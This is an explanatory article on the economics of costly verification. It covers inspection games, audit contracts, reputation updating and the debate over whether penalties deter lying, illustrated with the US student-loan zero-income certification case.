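# Costly verification and certification: how the price of checking a claim affects honesty and trust

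## The problem of checking a claim that may be false

The problem of costly verification arises when someone has to rely on another person's claim and must pay to find out whether it is true. A tax office faces it with every return, and an insurer with every reported loss. The theory comes from game theory, which studies decisions whose results depend on what other people decide, and from contract theory, which studies agreements between parties who know different things. Its main questions are how often people lie, how often others check their claims, and how both change when checking becomes cheaper or lying more profitable.

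Under the income-driven repayment plans for US student loans in the late 2010s, a borrower's monthly payment depended on income, and a borrower with no income paid nothing. Borrowers who reported taxable income had to document it, for example with a tax return or a pay stub. Borrowers who reported none ticked a box and signed the form, and the Department of Education, which makes the loans, generally told the companies handling them to accept the claim without checking it. In *Federal Student Loans* (2019), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, compared about 878,500 approved plans with a federal wage database. In about 95,100 of them, or 11 percent, the borrower had reported zero income but may have earned enough to owe a payment. About a third of those plans belonged to people with estimated wages of $45,000 a year or more.

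Nobody knows how many of these claims were lies. GAO estimated annual wages by multiplying one quarter's wages by four, so a borrower who worked in January, lost the job and applied in March would appear to have lied despite telling the truth. Other borrowers may have misread the question. The standard models exclude such mistakes because they assume that the person making the claim knows the truth, so any false claim is a lie.

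In these models, the borrower is the sender, the informed party who makes the claim. The department is the receiver, who relies on the claim and may pay to check it. Six quantities describe what is at stake for them.

| Symbol | Meaning | In the student-loan case |
| --- | --- | --- |
| c | Inspection cost: what the receiver pays for one check | $4 for a tax transcript, plus staff time and delay |
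| g | Gain from deception: what the sender earns from an undetected false claim | $182 a month for a single borrower with an income of $40,000 on a typical plan |
| f | Penalty: what the sender loses when a false claim comes to light | On paper, up to $20,000 and five years in prison |
| d | Detection probability: the chance that an inspection of a false claim exposes it | Below 1, since wage records generally omit the self-employed |
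| ℓ | Loss: what an undetected deception costs the receiver | The missing payments, plus any debt forgiven later |
| r | Recovery: what the receiver gains from exposing a deception | Payments it can collect after all |

The $4 is the fee that the IRS, the federal tax authority, charges banks and mortgage lenders for a transcript, which they can get only with the borrower's permission. It is a small part of the cost of inspection. In 2019 the department had no legal access to tax records or federal wage data for this purpose, and its officials told GAO that more checks would make an already complicated application slower and harder to complete. The penalty is also weaker than it looks, because the same officials knew of no borrower who had been investigated or punished for a false application. The deterrent is the penalty multiplied by the chance of incurring it. A $20,000 fine with a one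 in 10,000 chance of being imposed is an expected loss of $2, compared with a gain of about $2,200 a year.

Congress gave the Department of Education access to tax data in December 2019, and the Congressional Budget Office expected checks of this kind to save over $2 billion in a decade. Borrowers could still withhold consent and certify a zero income themselves. GAO reported that, as of December 2025, the department was planning to start verifying those claims by September 2026. The department's *Comment Request Income Driven Repayment Plan Request* (2026) gives July 1, 2028 as the legal deadline for closing the remaining income-contingent repayment plans.

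### Between a free check and no check

If checking costs nothing and never fails (c = 0 and d = 1), the lender checks every file and catches every false claim, so no borrower can profit from one. Townsend (1979), in *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification*, used this case as his point of comparison. If an investor always learned how a firm's project had turned out, the two could agree on any payments that depended on the result. Townsend then assumed that only the firm sees the result unless somebody pays to establish it, and asked which agreements are still possible.

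At the other extreme, no check is possible and the receiver has only the sender's word. Economists call this cheap talk. Sobel (2019), in *Lying and Deception in Games*, notes that every cheap-talk game has a "babbling" equilibrium, in which all senders send the same message and the receiver ignores it. If every borrower prefers a zero payment and nobody can check, every borrower ticks the box and the tick carries no information. Sobel defines a lie as a statement the speaker believes to be false, while deception requires a listener whose beliefs the statement can make worse. By these definitions, nearly all the borrowers are lying but none is deceiving anyone. Complete honesty can also be an equilibrium when sender and receiver want the same thing, as a patient and a doctor usually do, but the borrower and the lender want different things.

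Most real inspection costs fall between these extremes. A lender who checks every borrower spends money checking honest ones, but never checking encourages borrowers to lie.

### Who pays, who can promise, and how often they meet

Models of this middle ground differ mainly in three assumptions, and conclusions from one often fail in another.

Arrangements for checking a claim differ in who pays. In the loan case, the lender would pay. *Persuasion under the Threat of Verification* (2025) extends this arrangement to many receivers, each of whom hears a public message and then decides whether to pay to learn the truth. In other markets the sender buys the proof, paying a certification fee (k) to a third party such as an accountant or a testing laboratory. The sender, who already knows the answer, then decides whether to verify, so declining to buy a certificate may reveal something about the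 claim. *When Pricing Agents Meet Buying Agents* (2026) compares the two arrangements in a model of personalized pricing. In one regime buyers pay for their own inspections, and in the other they see a certified version of the seller's information, at a fixed cost that is subtracted from the seller's gain. In Townsend's model the informed side pays for verification, but he points out that it can pass the cost on through the terms of the deal, so the party that pays need not be the one that ends up poorer.

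Models also differ in whether the checker can commit, meaning bind itself in advance to a rule it may later prefer to break. Suppose a lender announces that it will check one claim in four, and this is enough to keep every borrower honest. Each check then costs c and finds nothing, so the lender does better by skipping the checks, and borrowers who foresee this go back to lying. A statute or contract that holds the lender to its rule solves this problem. In *Delegation with Costly Inspection* (2025), the receiver decides before hearing anything which inspections will follow each message, and is bound by that decision. *The Tension between Trust and Oversight in Long-term Relationships* (Achim and Knoepfle, 2025) assumes no commitment and cites foreign aid, where donors tend to keep paying after recipients have broken the conditions. In *Reputation and Delegated Public Spending* (Ablyatifov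 and Lukyanov, 2025), a grant administrator can commit to the current period's audit program but not to any later one.

The last is whether the parties meet once or repeatedly. In a single encounter only the penalty can deter a lie, but in a long relationship the sender can also lose future business. How much that matters depends on the discount factor (δ), the weight between 0 and 1 that a player gives to next period's payoff relative to today's. For example, if a borrower caught lying would lose 10 in every period from the next one onward, with δ = 0.9 that loss is worth 10 × 0.9 / (1 − 0.9) = 90 today, which outweighs a one-time gain of 50 if discovery is certain. With δ = 0.5 it is worth only 10, so the borrower lies. Ablyatifov and Lukyanov leave out fines, so an agency that could pocket its grant carries out the project only to keep receiving grants.

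### Nash equilibrium and mixed strategies

Predictions in this field are usually Nash equilibria. A Nash equilibrium is a set of plans, one for each player, in which no player could do better by changing only their own plan. For example, suppose an undetected lie earns the borrower 100 and costs the lender 100, while a detected lie costs the borrower 300. A check costs the lender 20 and always finds the truth. If it exposes a lie, the lender recovers only the payment that was due, so r = 0.

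No combination of fixed choices is a Nash equilibrium here, because one side would always do better by switching. If the lender never checks, the borrower lies. If the borrower is sure to lie, the lender checks, since checking costs 20 and 100 is at stake. If the lender is sure to check, the borrower tells the truth, but then the lender can save the 20 by not checking.

The cycle stops when each side uses a mixed strategy, which means choosing at random with set probabilities. Suppose the lender checks with probability p, called the inspection rate. At p = 0.2, a lie brings the borrower 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 300 = 20 on average, so the borrower always lies. At p = 0.3, a lie brings −20 on average, so the borrower never lies. At p = 0.25, the average is zero and the borrower is indifferent. The lender has to check at exactly this rate, because at any other rate the borrower would either always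 lie or never lie, and both would restart the cycle. By the same reasoning, the borrower has to lie with a probability that leaves the lender indifferent between checking and not checking.

Random checking can seem an odd account of behavior, because few lenders decide at random and an indifferent player has no positive reason to pick the required probability over any other. A common answer is that the randomness comes from differences between people. Both *Persuasion under the Threat of Verification* and *When Pricing Agents Meet Buying Agents* give each receiver a private inspection cost, drawn from an evenly spread range of values. Each receiver then checks only if the check is worth more than it costs. If costs are spread evenly from 0 to 80 and a check is worth 20, the quarter of receivers with costs below 20 will check. A sender who cannot see the costs therefore faces a 25 percent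 chance of inspection.

### Bayes' rule

A check also changes what the receiver believes, and Bayes' rule gives the size of the change. Suppose 20 of 100 claims are false, and an inspection exposes a false claim three times in four (d = 0.75). If the receiver inspects all 100, the 80 true claims pass and so do 5 of the false ones. A claim that passes is therefore true with probability 80/85, or about 94 percent, up from 80 percent before the inspection.

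The same arithmetic applies to beliefs about people. Many models have two kinds of sender: a committed honest sender, who never lies, and a strategic sender, who lies when it pays. The receiver cannot tell them apart by looking. The sender's reputation (λ) is the probability that the receiver currently gives to the committed kind. Say that λ = 0.6 and that strategic senders tell the truth half the time. Out of 100 senders, 60 are honest by commitment and another 20 happen to be honest on this occasion, so a perfect check clears 80. Of those, 60 are the committed kind, and a cleared sender's reputation rises to 60/80 = 0.75. In general, if h is the probability that a strategic sender tells the truth, a clean check moves reputation from λ to

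λ′ = λ / (λ + (1 − λ)h).

One exposed lie reduces a sender's reputation to zero, since a committed sender never lies. If h = 1, the formula gives λ′ = λ, because when all strategic senders tell the truth, passing a check is no evidence that a sender is committed.

### What trust and honesty refer to

Economists use "trust" to mean at least three things: a belief that the sender is honest, which reputation measures; the act of relying on the claim, by making the loan or paying out the grant; or a decision not to check. Reiersen (2017), in *Trust as belief or behavior?*, finds little agreement on the definition, with economists generally treating trust as a belief about what others will do and the social theorist Jon Elster holding that to trust is to act with few precautions.

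Perret, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling trust from cooperation*, agree with Elster. They object that game theorists often measure trust by how much people cooperate, which confuses cooperation with one of its causes. In their model, a trusting player watches a partner closely until the partner has built up a sufficient record of cooperation, then checks only occasionally. This definition lets an observer measure trust by counting inspections, without knowing what anyone thinks.

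A lack of checking is weak evidence of trust, because people have other reasons not to check. In Achim and Knoepfle's model, a receiver whose belief in the sender is high approves funding without inspecting, a state they call "blind trust". When the belief is very low, the receiver does not inspect either, because there is no funding to protect; they call this "blind distrust". Counting inspections would not distinguish the two states. The Department of Education relied on claims of zero income without verifying them, but it had never assessed how likely they were to be fraudulent, so its conduct is poor evidence that it believed borrowers were honest.

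The difference matters when inspection costs change. Ablyatifov and Lukyanov derive a trust threshold, the reputation above which inspection is no longer worth its cost to the receiver. In their model it equals 1 − c/b, where c is the cost of inspection and b is the public benefit of a completed project. With b = 100 and c = 20, the threshold is 0.8. If the cost falls to 5, the threshold rises to 0.95, and an agency with a reputation of 0.9, which used to receive its money unaudited, now faces audits even though the administrator's opinion of it has not changed.

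"Honesty" also has two meanings. It can describe conduct, which the deception rate (a) measures as the overall probability of a false claim, averaged over committed and strategic senders. It can also describe a type of person. A deception rate of 20 percent could come from a population with no committed senders, in which everyone lies one time in five, or from one in which 80 percent never lie and the rest always do. If all inspections ended, the first population might start lying every time, while the second would still have a deception rate of 20 percent.

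Some experimental evidence supports dividing people into types. In *Would I lie to you?*, Hurkens and Kartik (2008) reanalyzed an earlier experiment on lying by the economist Uri Gneezy and ran similar ones of their own. In both sets of data, they could not reject the hypothesis that some people never lie and the rest lie whenever they prefer the outcome of lying. This is weaker than confirming the hypothesis, since other mixtures of motives might produce the same choices.

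A receiver may never be able to tell from inspection records alone whether an agency is committed to honesty or is honest only where an audit program is in place. In Ablyatifov and Lukyanov's equilibrium, a strategic agency can see which projects have an audit program before it acts. Once it has reached the trust threshold, it completes every project that has one and keeps the money from every project that doesn't. Its audits therefore come back clean indefinitely, just as a committed agency's would.

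## One encounter without commitment: how often people lie and how often they are checked

The borrower and the lender are playing what game theorists call an inspection game. In its simplest form the two sides meet once. The sender chooses whether to lie and the receiver chooses whether to check. Neither sees the other's choice before making their own, and the receiver has made no binding promise about how often it will check. Lukyanov (2026), in *Audit Silence and the Capacity Trap*, solves this game as the final period of a longer relationship between a firm and an inspector. It has these payoffs:

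| | Receiver checks | Receiver does not check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sender tells the truth | Sender: 0. Receiver: −c | Sender: 0. Receiver: 0 |
| Sender lies | Sender: (1 − d)g − df. Receiver: dr − (1 − d)ℓ − c | Sender: g. Receiver: −ℓ |

When the receiver checks a lie, each player's payoff is an average over two outcomes. With probability d the check exposes the lie, so the sender loses f and the receiver gains r. Otherwise the lie succeeds as it would have without a check, except that the receiver still loses c.

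### The two indifference conditions

Suppose the receiver checks with probability p. A lie then comes to light with probability pd, and on average it brings the sender (1 − pd)g − pdf, which simplifies to g − pd(g + f). The truth brings zero. The sender is therefore indifferent between lying and telling the truth when

p = g / [d(g + f)].

Now suppose a claim is false with probability a. A check costs c for certain. With probability ad it exposes a lie, which spares the receiver the loss ℓ and brings in the recovery r. Checking is therefore worth ad(r + ℓ) − c more than not checking, and the receiver is indifferent when

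a = c / [d(r + ℓ)].

The only Nash equilibrium has both sides at these rates, provided that their preferences run in a circle, as in the loan example. Their preferences do so when checking a sender who is certain to lie is worth the cost, so c < d(r + ℓ), and a sender who is certain to be checked prefers to tell the truth, so df > (1 − d)g. *Inspection and crime prevention* (Kolokoltsov, Passi and Yang, 2013) imposes equivalent conditions on its own version of the game. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) derives the mixed equilibrium of a longer game from the same circular pattern.

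For the loan example, the formulas give the inspection rate of 0.25 found earlier and a deception rate of 20/100 = 0.20. The deception rate is an average over all senders, so if half of them were always honest, the other half would have to lie 40 percent of the time.

### Changing one number at a time

Let g = 1, f = 4, r = ℓ = 1, c = 0.3 and d = 1. Lukyanov uses these values in an example, but with slightly imperfect checks. The inspection rate is 1/5 = 0.20 and the deception rate is 0.3/2 = 0.15. The table shows what happens when one value changes and the rest stay the same.

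| Change | Inspection rate (p) | Deception rate (a) | Undetected lies, as a share of all claims | Receiver's average payoff |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.12 | −0.15 |
| Inspection cost c = 0.6 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.24 | −0.30 |
| Gain from deception g = 2 | 0.33 | 0.15 | 0.10 | −0.15 |
| Penalty f = 8 | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.13 | −0.15 |
| Detection probability d = 0.75 | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.16 | −0.20 |

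In this game, the inspection cost affects how often people lie but not how often the receiver checks. Doubling the cost doubles lying, while the receiver checks as often as before, at twice the total cost. If the inspection cost fell from 0.3 to 0.03, the deception rate would fall to 1.5 percent and the receiver would still check one claim in five.

Doubling the gain from deception does not change how often senders lie, but it raises the inspection rate to one third. Strategic senders do not benefit from the larger gain. Their average payoff is zero in every row of the table because they are always indifferent between lying and making an honest claim that yields nothing.

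Doubling the penalty also leaves lying unchanged, and the receiver responds by checking less. It therefore catches fewer lies, and the share of claims that are undetected lies rises from 12 to about 13 percent. The receiver saves about 0.027 per claim on checks but loses the same amount, half to additional undetected lies and half to recoveries it no longer makes.

When checks are less accurate, the receiver checks more often, which keeps the chance of exposing any given lie at 20 percent. Each check is also worth less to the receiver, so checking is worthwhile only if more of the claims are false.

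### Why each side's behavior depends on the other's payoffs

A sender facing twice the penalty does respond to it, but the receiver then responds to the sender, and the sender ends up lying just as often. This looks wrong at first because people normally respond to their own incentives.

Suppose a legislature raises the penalty from 4 to 8 while the receiver goes on checking one claim in five. A lie now brings 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 8 = −0.8 on average, so strategic senders stop lying. The receiver's checks then find nothing but still cost 0.3 each, so the receiver cuts back. Once it checks fewer than one claim in nine, lying is profitable again. The receiver has no reason to resume checking until 15 percent of claims are false, the point at which a check brings in as much as it costs. The higher penalty doesn't change this threshold, because it affects neither the cost of a check nor the value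 of exposing a lie.

The same reasoning explains why the inspection cost does not affect the inspection rate. When checks become more expensive, the receiver would like to do fewer of them. But if it did, every strategic sender would lie, and checking would be worthwhile again even at the higher cost.

So far g and ℓ have varied separately, but in many deceptions the sender's gain is the receiver's loss, so the two rise together. For example, a policyholder who inflates an insurance claim by $1,000 takes $1,000 from the insurer. Raising both g and ℓ from 1 to 2 raises the inspection rate to 2/6 = 0.33 and lowers the deception rate to 0.3/3 = 0.10. Lies become rarer when more money is at stake because the receiver will check at a lower level of suspicion. The receiver is still worse off, since its average loss (aℓ) rises from 0.15 to 0.20.

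Kolokoltsov and colleagues also assume that the inspector keeps the fine, so r = f as well as ℓ = g. The deception rate is then c / [d(g + f)], so the penalty does affect lying. With g = 1, c = 0.3 and perfect checks, raising the fine from 4 to 8 cuts lying from 6 percent to about 3 percent and inspection from 20 percent to 11 percent.

### When checking or lying stops being a close call

If c exceeds d(r + ℓ), a check costs more than it brings in even when the claim is certain to be false, so nobody inspects and every strategic sender lies. In the example this happens once c passes 2. In *Penalty and crime with lumpy choices* (2002), Franckx proves the corresponding result for a regulator and a polluter. If inspecting even the worst offender isn't worth the cost, the regulator never inspects, the polluter spends nothing on compliance, and the size of the fine doesn't matter because nobody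 ever pays it.

As c rises from 0.3 towards 2, lying climbs from 15 percent towards 100 percent, but the receiver keeps checking one claim in five. Past 2, checking stops altogether, so it is hard to tell from the inspection rate that c is nearing this point. An inaccurate check can have the same effect as an expensive one. With c still at 0.3, a test that catches one lie in ten gains the receiver at most 0.1 × 2 = 0.2, which is less than it costs, so the receiver won't use it.

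Lying can also be worthwhile under constant inspection. Suppose g = 1, checks expose 60 percent of lies, and the penalty is 0.5. A sender who is certain to be checked still gains 0.4 × 1 − 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.1 by lying. Every strategic sender lies, and with c = 0.3 the receiver checks every claim. Raising the penalty to 0.6 changes neither side's behavior. Raising it to 1 makes lying unprofitable when inspection is certain, and the deception rate drops from 100 percent to 0.3 / (0.6 × 2) = 25 percent. Raising it to 2 leaves the deception rate at 25 percent and only reduces inspection. Franckx finds a similar outcome among polluters who are certain to be inspected but pay the fine because complying would cost more.

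A shortage of inspectors can have the same result. Lukyanov considers inspectors who may be unable to carry out all the audits they want. If the highest audit rate a firm can expect is below g / [d(g + f)], a strategic firm violates the rules even when the inspector audits as much as it can. In the numerical example, a receiver with the staff to check only 10 percent of claims can't reach the required 20 percent, so every strategic sender lies. A penalty of 12 would lower the required rate to 1/13, or about 8 percent, which the staff could manage, and lying would fall to 15 percent. A receiver with too few inspectors therefore has a much stronger reason to want higher penalties than one that can check as often as it likes.

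### From arms control to auditing

The earliest inspection games concerned arms control. *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements* (Dresher, 1962), a RAND Corporation memorandum, studied an inspector who may examine only a fixed number of items or events, such as weapons coming off an assembly line or seismic events that might be secret nuclear tests. The inspector pays no fee for a check, but each check leaves one fewer for later.

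A game with two days and one inspection shows how this works. The violator gains 1 if a violation succeeds and loses 1 if the inspector catches it, and the inspector's payoffs are the reverse. After the first day, the violator knows that the second day is safe if the inspector has already come and guarded if not. By von Stengel's formulas, the inspector should come on the first day with probability 1/3, and the violator should act that day with the same probability. The violator then succeeds with probability 4/9, is caught with probability 1/9, and never acts with probability 4/9.

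Ferguson and Melolidakis, in *On the Inspection Game*, recast the problem as a game between a customs inspector and a smuggler. Dresher had treated it as zero-sum, meaning that whatever one side wins the other loses. Maschler (1966), in *A price leadership method for solving the inspector's non-constant-sum game*, dropped that assumption, which fits arms control poorly because both sides may prefer a treaty that holds. He also let the inspector announce its inspection probabilities in advance, which can sharply reduce violations.

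Von Stengel extended Dresher's game to cover someone who may commit several violations for different rewards, such as a series of thefts of nuclear material that together would be enough for a bomb. The inspector's best schedule does not depend on how many violations the other side intends or how many have already succeeded. This matters in practice because an inspector usually cannot know what happened on days without an inspection.

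According to *Inspection games in arms control* (Avenhaus, Canty and colleagues, 1996), work on treaties dealt mainly with a nuclear test ban until about 1968, when the Non-Proliferation Treaty shifted attention to accounting for nuclear material. After 1985, researchers turned to agreements on missiles, conventional forces and chemical weapons. By 2002, when Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir surveyed the field in *Inspection games*, the applications included auditing, insurance and environmental monitoring. The survey treats inspection as a statistical test with the unusual difficulty that the person inspected may have altered the data to hide a violation. Such tests can also raise false alarms, which the two-by-two game leaves out by assuming that an honest sender always passes.

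### The dispute over penalties

The political scientist George Tsebelis used the game's result about penalties to criticize policy analysis more generally. The economist Gary Becker had suggested in 1968 that the best way to enforce a law was to combine very high penalties with a low chance of catching offenders, which saves money on enforcement. Tsebelis (1989), in *The Abuse of Probability in Political Analysis*, objected that such reasoning treats the chance of being caught like the chance of rain, as if it didn't depend on how people behave. He called this mistake the Robinson Crusoe fallacy. A driver deciding whether to speed can't take the chance of meeting a patrol as given, because the police choose where to patrol and respond to how people drive. Tsebelis concluded that at equilibrium a change in the penalty affects how often the police enforce the law but not how often people commit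 crimes, a claim he made the title of a later article, *Penalty has no Impact on Crime* (1990).

The algebra behind Tsebelis's result is correct, and critics mostly attacked its assumptions. In *Crime and Punishment* (1990), an exchange with Ordeshook and Tsebelis, William Bianco argued for a model in which the same game is played repeatedly. Weissing and Ostrom (1991) concluded that the result holds in some cases and fails in others.

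A police force or tax office faces many small offenders, none of whom is playing a private game against it, but that alone doesn't overturn the result. With thousands of senders who each gain a different amount from lying, those with the most to gain lie and the rest don't, so nobody needs to randomize. As long as every check costs 0.3 and exposing a lie is worth 2, the receiver will still adjust its inspection rate until 15 percent of claims are false, whatever the penalty.

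The result fails if checks differ in cost. Suppose there are many receivers, with inspection costs spread evenly from 0 to 1.5. A receiver checks if the cost is less than 2a, the expected value of a check. With the original penalty of 4, the equilibrium is the same as before: 15 percent of claims are false, and the 20 percent of receivers with costs below 0.3 check. If the penalty rises to 8, an inspection rate of 11 percent is enough to deter further lying. Only receivers with costs below 0.17 then need to check, and they will do so even if just 8 percent of claims are false. Doubling the penalty therefore cuts lying almost in half, while doubling the gain from deception instead would raise it to 25 percent.

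This is a serious problem for Tsebelis's claim, because differences in cost are also the usual explanation for why checking looks random. A single authority can face rising costs too, if it handles the easiest cases first or has to pay overtime for extra inspections. Kolokoltsov and colleagues allow for this in their model of a large population by making the total cost of enforcement a general function of the share of people inspected.

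Hirshleifer and Rasmusen (1992), in *Are Equilibrium Strategies Unaffected by Incentives?*, give two other reasons to doubt this result. It fails if the authority moves first, for example by committing to an announced inspection rate. When both sides move at once, it holds only if the set of choices is limited and the change in payoffs is small enough. Most people who lie to a tax office can choose how much income to hide, and a penalty may change that choice.

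For example, suppose a sender can tell the truth, tell a small lie worth 1 or tell a big lie worth 3. A check costs 0.5 and never fails. Exposing a small lie is worth 1 to the receiver, counting the loss avoided and the recovery, and exposing a big one is worth 4. The penalties are 4 for a small lie and 7 for a big one. In equilibrium, the receiver checks 30 percent of claims, 12.5 percent of claims are big lies, and the sender never tells small ones. Raising the penalty for a big lie to 10 makes the receiver check less often but doesn't change how often the sender lies. Raising it to 13 eliminates big lies, but half of all claims are then small lies.

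Franckx proves a general version of this pattern. Fines determine which levels of compliance people choose between, while the costs and benefits of inspection determine how often they choose each one. This supports Hirshleifer and Rasmusen on large changes in fines and Tsebelis on small ones. Tsebelis had replied to his critics in *Penalty and Crime* (1993) with two further models, one in which each side is uncertain about the other and one with more than two choices. In both, penalties again changed police behavior but not crime.

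Inspectors may also care about the penalty. Tsebelis's result holds only if r stays the same when f changes, which is plausible for a police officer on a fixed salary but less so for a tax authority that collects the fines. *Is the Severity of the Penalty an Effective Deterrent?* (2016) makes this objection about tax evasion, where the two sides' payoffs are not independent. If collecting a larger fine raises r, a higher penalty reduces lying. But an inspector may dislike imposing a penalty that seems too harsh. If doubling the penalty in the original example lowered r from 1 to 0.5, lying would rise from 15 to 20 percent.

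Rewards for honesty can backfire in the same way. Suppose the receiver must pay a bonus of 0.5 to every honest sender it checks. This makes checking honest people more expensive, and the deception rate in the original example rises to (0.3 + 0.5) / (2 + 0.5) = 32 percent. In *Encouraging Compliance*, Nosenzo, Offerman and colleagues (2014) also predict that fines reduce violations and bonuses increase them in their own inspection game, but in their experiment only the fines had close to the predicted effect.

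All of these arguments concern equilibrium, and people may take a long time to get there. Each sender in Kolokoltsov and colleagues' model occasionally looks at how others are doing and switches to whatever seems to work better, without calculating anything. After a rise in the penalty, liars do worse than honest people while the inspection rate stays the same, so lying declines. It rises again only after inspectors notice that they are finding fewer lies and cut back. If a legislature sets inspection budgets years in advance, a higher penalty could deter people for years, even if Tsebelis is right about the equilibrium. *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making* offers a related explanation in its title, that penalties work because people don't think through how inspectors will react.

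When senders learn slowly, inspectors also have a reason to behave differently. Andreozzi (2010), in *Inspection games with long-run inspectors*, studies a single inspector who plans ahead and faces a population of would-be offenders with short horizons and limited rationality. In the one-shot game, a receiver checks only for what the check may find today. An inspector who expects today's checks to discourage lying next year may keep checking even when fewer than 15 percent of claims are false.

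## Audits promised in advance: costly state verification

In the inspection game, the sender can only guess how often the receiver will check. A lender can instead write its inspection plan into the loan agreement. If a court will enforce that plan, the borrower knows before reporting an income whether the report will lead to an audit and what payment will follow. Economists call this arrangement costly state verification. The "state" is the fact only one side can see, such as a firm's earnings.

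Townsend introduced the idea to explain two features of everyday contracts. A small firm that has issued a bond owes the same amount in a good year as in a mediocre one, and insurance policies often have a deductible, so small losses go uninsured. In theory, people who dislike risk should instead sign agreements whose payments vary with everything that might happen to them. Townsend thought the cost of establishing the facts might explain both features.

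### Why unchecked reports all carry the same payment

In Townsend's model, a borrower and a lender sign a contract before either knows what the borrower will earn. The contract lists the incomes that will lead to an audit and the payment due at each income. Only the borrower sees the income when it arrives. An audit reveals it without error but uses up resources. The borrower bears this cost in Townsend's model, but in the examples that follow the lender pays c for each audit.

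Suppose a contract requires no audit when a borrower reports an income of 0.7 or 0.9, and sets payments of 0.4 and 0.5 respectively. A borrower who has earned 0.9 will report 0.7 and keep the extra 0.1. Whenever unaudited reports carry different payments, borrowers will choose the one with the lowest payment, so the contract might as well set a single payment, D, for all of them.

Payments can vary among audited reports, because the audit shows which payment is due, but none can exceed D. Suppose D is 0.4 and a borrower with an income of 0.6 faces an audit and a payment of 0.5. That borrower would instead report an income that isn't audited and pay 0.4.

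For a borrower with no other money, these two conditions nearly determine the form of the contract. A borrower who earns less than the fixed payment D cannot pay it, so the contract has to provide for an audit at every income below D. At higher incomes an audit would be wasteful, since the lender could not collect more than the D it receives without one. The borrower therefore pays D when income is at least D, and otherwise is audited and pays less. This contract is a loan with face value D, in which bankruptcy serves as the audit.

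Townsend reaches a similar contract by assuming that the borrower dislikes risk. Moving audits from middling incomes to the same number of cases at the lowest incomes leaves the expected cost of auditing unchanged, but the borrower now gets relief from the fixed payment when money is shortest and relief is worth most. The best contract therefore calls for audits only when income is below some cutoff. If the contract is an insurance policy, the fixed payment is the premium, and the policyholder files a claim only when the loss exceeds the deductible.

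The two versions differ in what happens after an audit. Townsend's risk-averse borrower keeps something in bankruptcy, and the lender may have to pay the borrower. *Incentive-Compatible Debt Contracts* (Gale and Hellwig, 1985) proves that the best contract in its model is the standard debt contract, in which the lender takes everything a bankrupt borrower has.

### How the inspection cost affects a loan

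Suppose a firm with no money of its own needs to borrow 0.3 for a project whose income is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The average income is 0.5, so the project is worth 0.2 more than it costs. Competition among lenders keeps the face value of the debt at the lowest level that lets a lender break even.

With probability 1 − D the firm earns at least D and pays D, which brings the lender D(1 − D) on average. With probability D the firm earns less and the lender takes all of it, which brings in D²/2 on average. The lender also pays for an audit with probability D. To recover its 0.3, it needs

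D − D²/2 − cD = 0.3.

Because income is spread evenly from 0 to 1, the face value D is also the share of loans that end in an audit.

| Inspection cost (c) | Face value and audit rate (D) | Interest rate | Average spending on audits | Firm's average profit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.37 | 23% | 0 | 0.200 |
| 0.1 | 0.44 | 47% | 0.044 | 0.156 |
| 0.2 | 0.60 | 100% | 0.120 | 0.080 |
| 0.225 | 0.75 | 150% | 0.169 | 0.031 |
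| 0.25 | No loan | | | 0 |

Audits become more frequent when each one costs more, because the lender raises D to recover the cost and more firms then fail to earn D. The extra audits push D up further. Doubling the cost of an audit from 0.1 to 0.2 nearly triples spending on audits. The lender pays the auditor, but the firm bears the whole cost because the lender only breaks even.

If an audit costs more than about 0.225, no face value D lets a lender recover a loan of 0.3 on average. Raising D brings in more money only from the firms that can pay the higher amount, a share of 1 − D, and it also leads to more audits. Once 1 − D has fallen to c, the cost of an audit, raising D further costs the lender more than it brings in. The most a lender can collect on average, after paying for audits, is therefore (1 − c)²/2. At c = 0.25 that is about 0.28, so nobody will lend 0.3.

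Some of the refused loans would have been worthwhile. At c = 0.23, a loan with a face value of 0.77 would make the firm and the lender better off by a combined 0.023. But the lender would lose about 0.004, and the firm has no money to cover that loss. A firm with savings of 0.1 would need to borrow only 0.2, and a lender could break even on that loan with a face value of 0.4, even at c = 0.3. High inspection costs therefore first shut out firms that have no money of their own.

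The example also shows why the lender takes everything in bankruptcy. Leniency would require a higher fixed payment, D, and therefore more audits. With c = 0.05 and full recovery, D is 0.40. If the lender took only half of a bankrupt firm's income, it would have to raise D to 0.60 to break even, and it would audit 60 percent of firms instead of 40 percent. Lecture notes from Hitotsubashi University give the general proof, which replaces any contract that is lenient in bankruptcy with a debt contract that leaves the borrower equally well off on average. The new contract's fixed payment is no higher than the old one's, so it needs no more audits, and the lender keeps any savings.

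Gale and Hellwig also let the amount invested vary, and found that it never exceeds what the two sides would choose if information were free. It is lower than that whenever a costly bankruptcy is possible. Each extra dollar borrowed raises the loan's face value and therefore the chance of an audit, so the return on that dollar has to cover some of the audit cost as well as the dollar itself. Gale and Hellwig also give conditions under which an increase in the borrower's wealth must reduce total investment, even though a richer borrower needs a smaller loan.

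The link between higher costs and more inspection depends on the firm's need for a fixed sum. In Townsend's insurance example, verification costs a fixed share of each payout. When that share is zero, the policy covers every loss and the insurer verifies every claim. As the share approaches one, the deductible grows until no insurance is left and the insurer has nothing to verify. A policyholder can respond to expensive verification by buying less cover, but the firm can't go ahead with its project unless it raises the full 0.3.

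### The revelation principle

The deception rate is zero in every row of the table. In the one-shot game, a higher inspection cost led to more lying and left the inspection rate unchanged. Here it instead changes the inspection rate, the firm's profit and whether the loan takes place. The zero rate results from how economists write down these contracts, so it is weak evidence about whether debtors are honest.

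*The Tax Compliance*, a 1986 Caltech magazine article, describes a tax audit policy that Jennifer Reinganum and Louis Wilde studied at the university. The tax office announces that it will audit everyone who reports an income below a cutoff and nobody else. People who earn less than the cutoff tell the truth because they are certain to be audited. Everyone who earns more lies and reports exactly the cutoff. If the office changes the tax schedule so that everyone above the cutoff owes the tax due at the cutoff, high earners can report their true incomes and pay the same tax as before. The office then collects the same money and carries out the same audits, without anyone lying.

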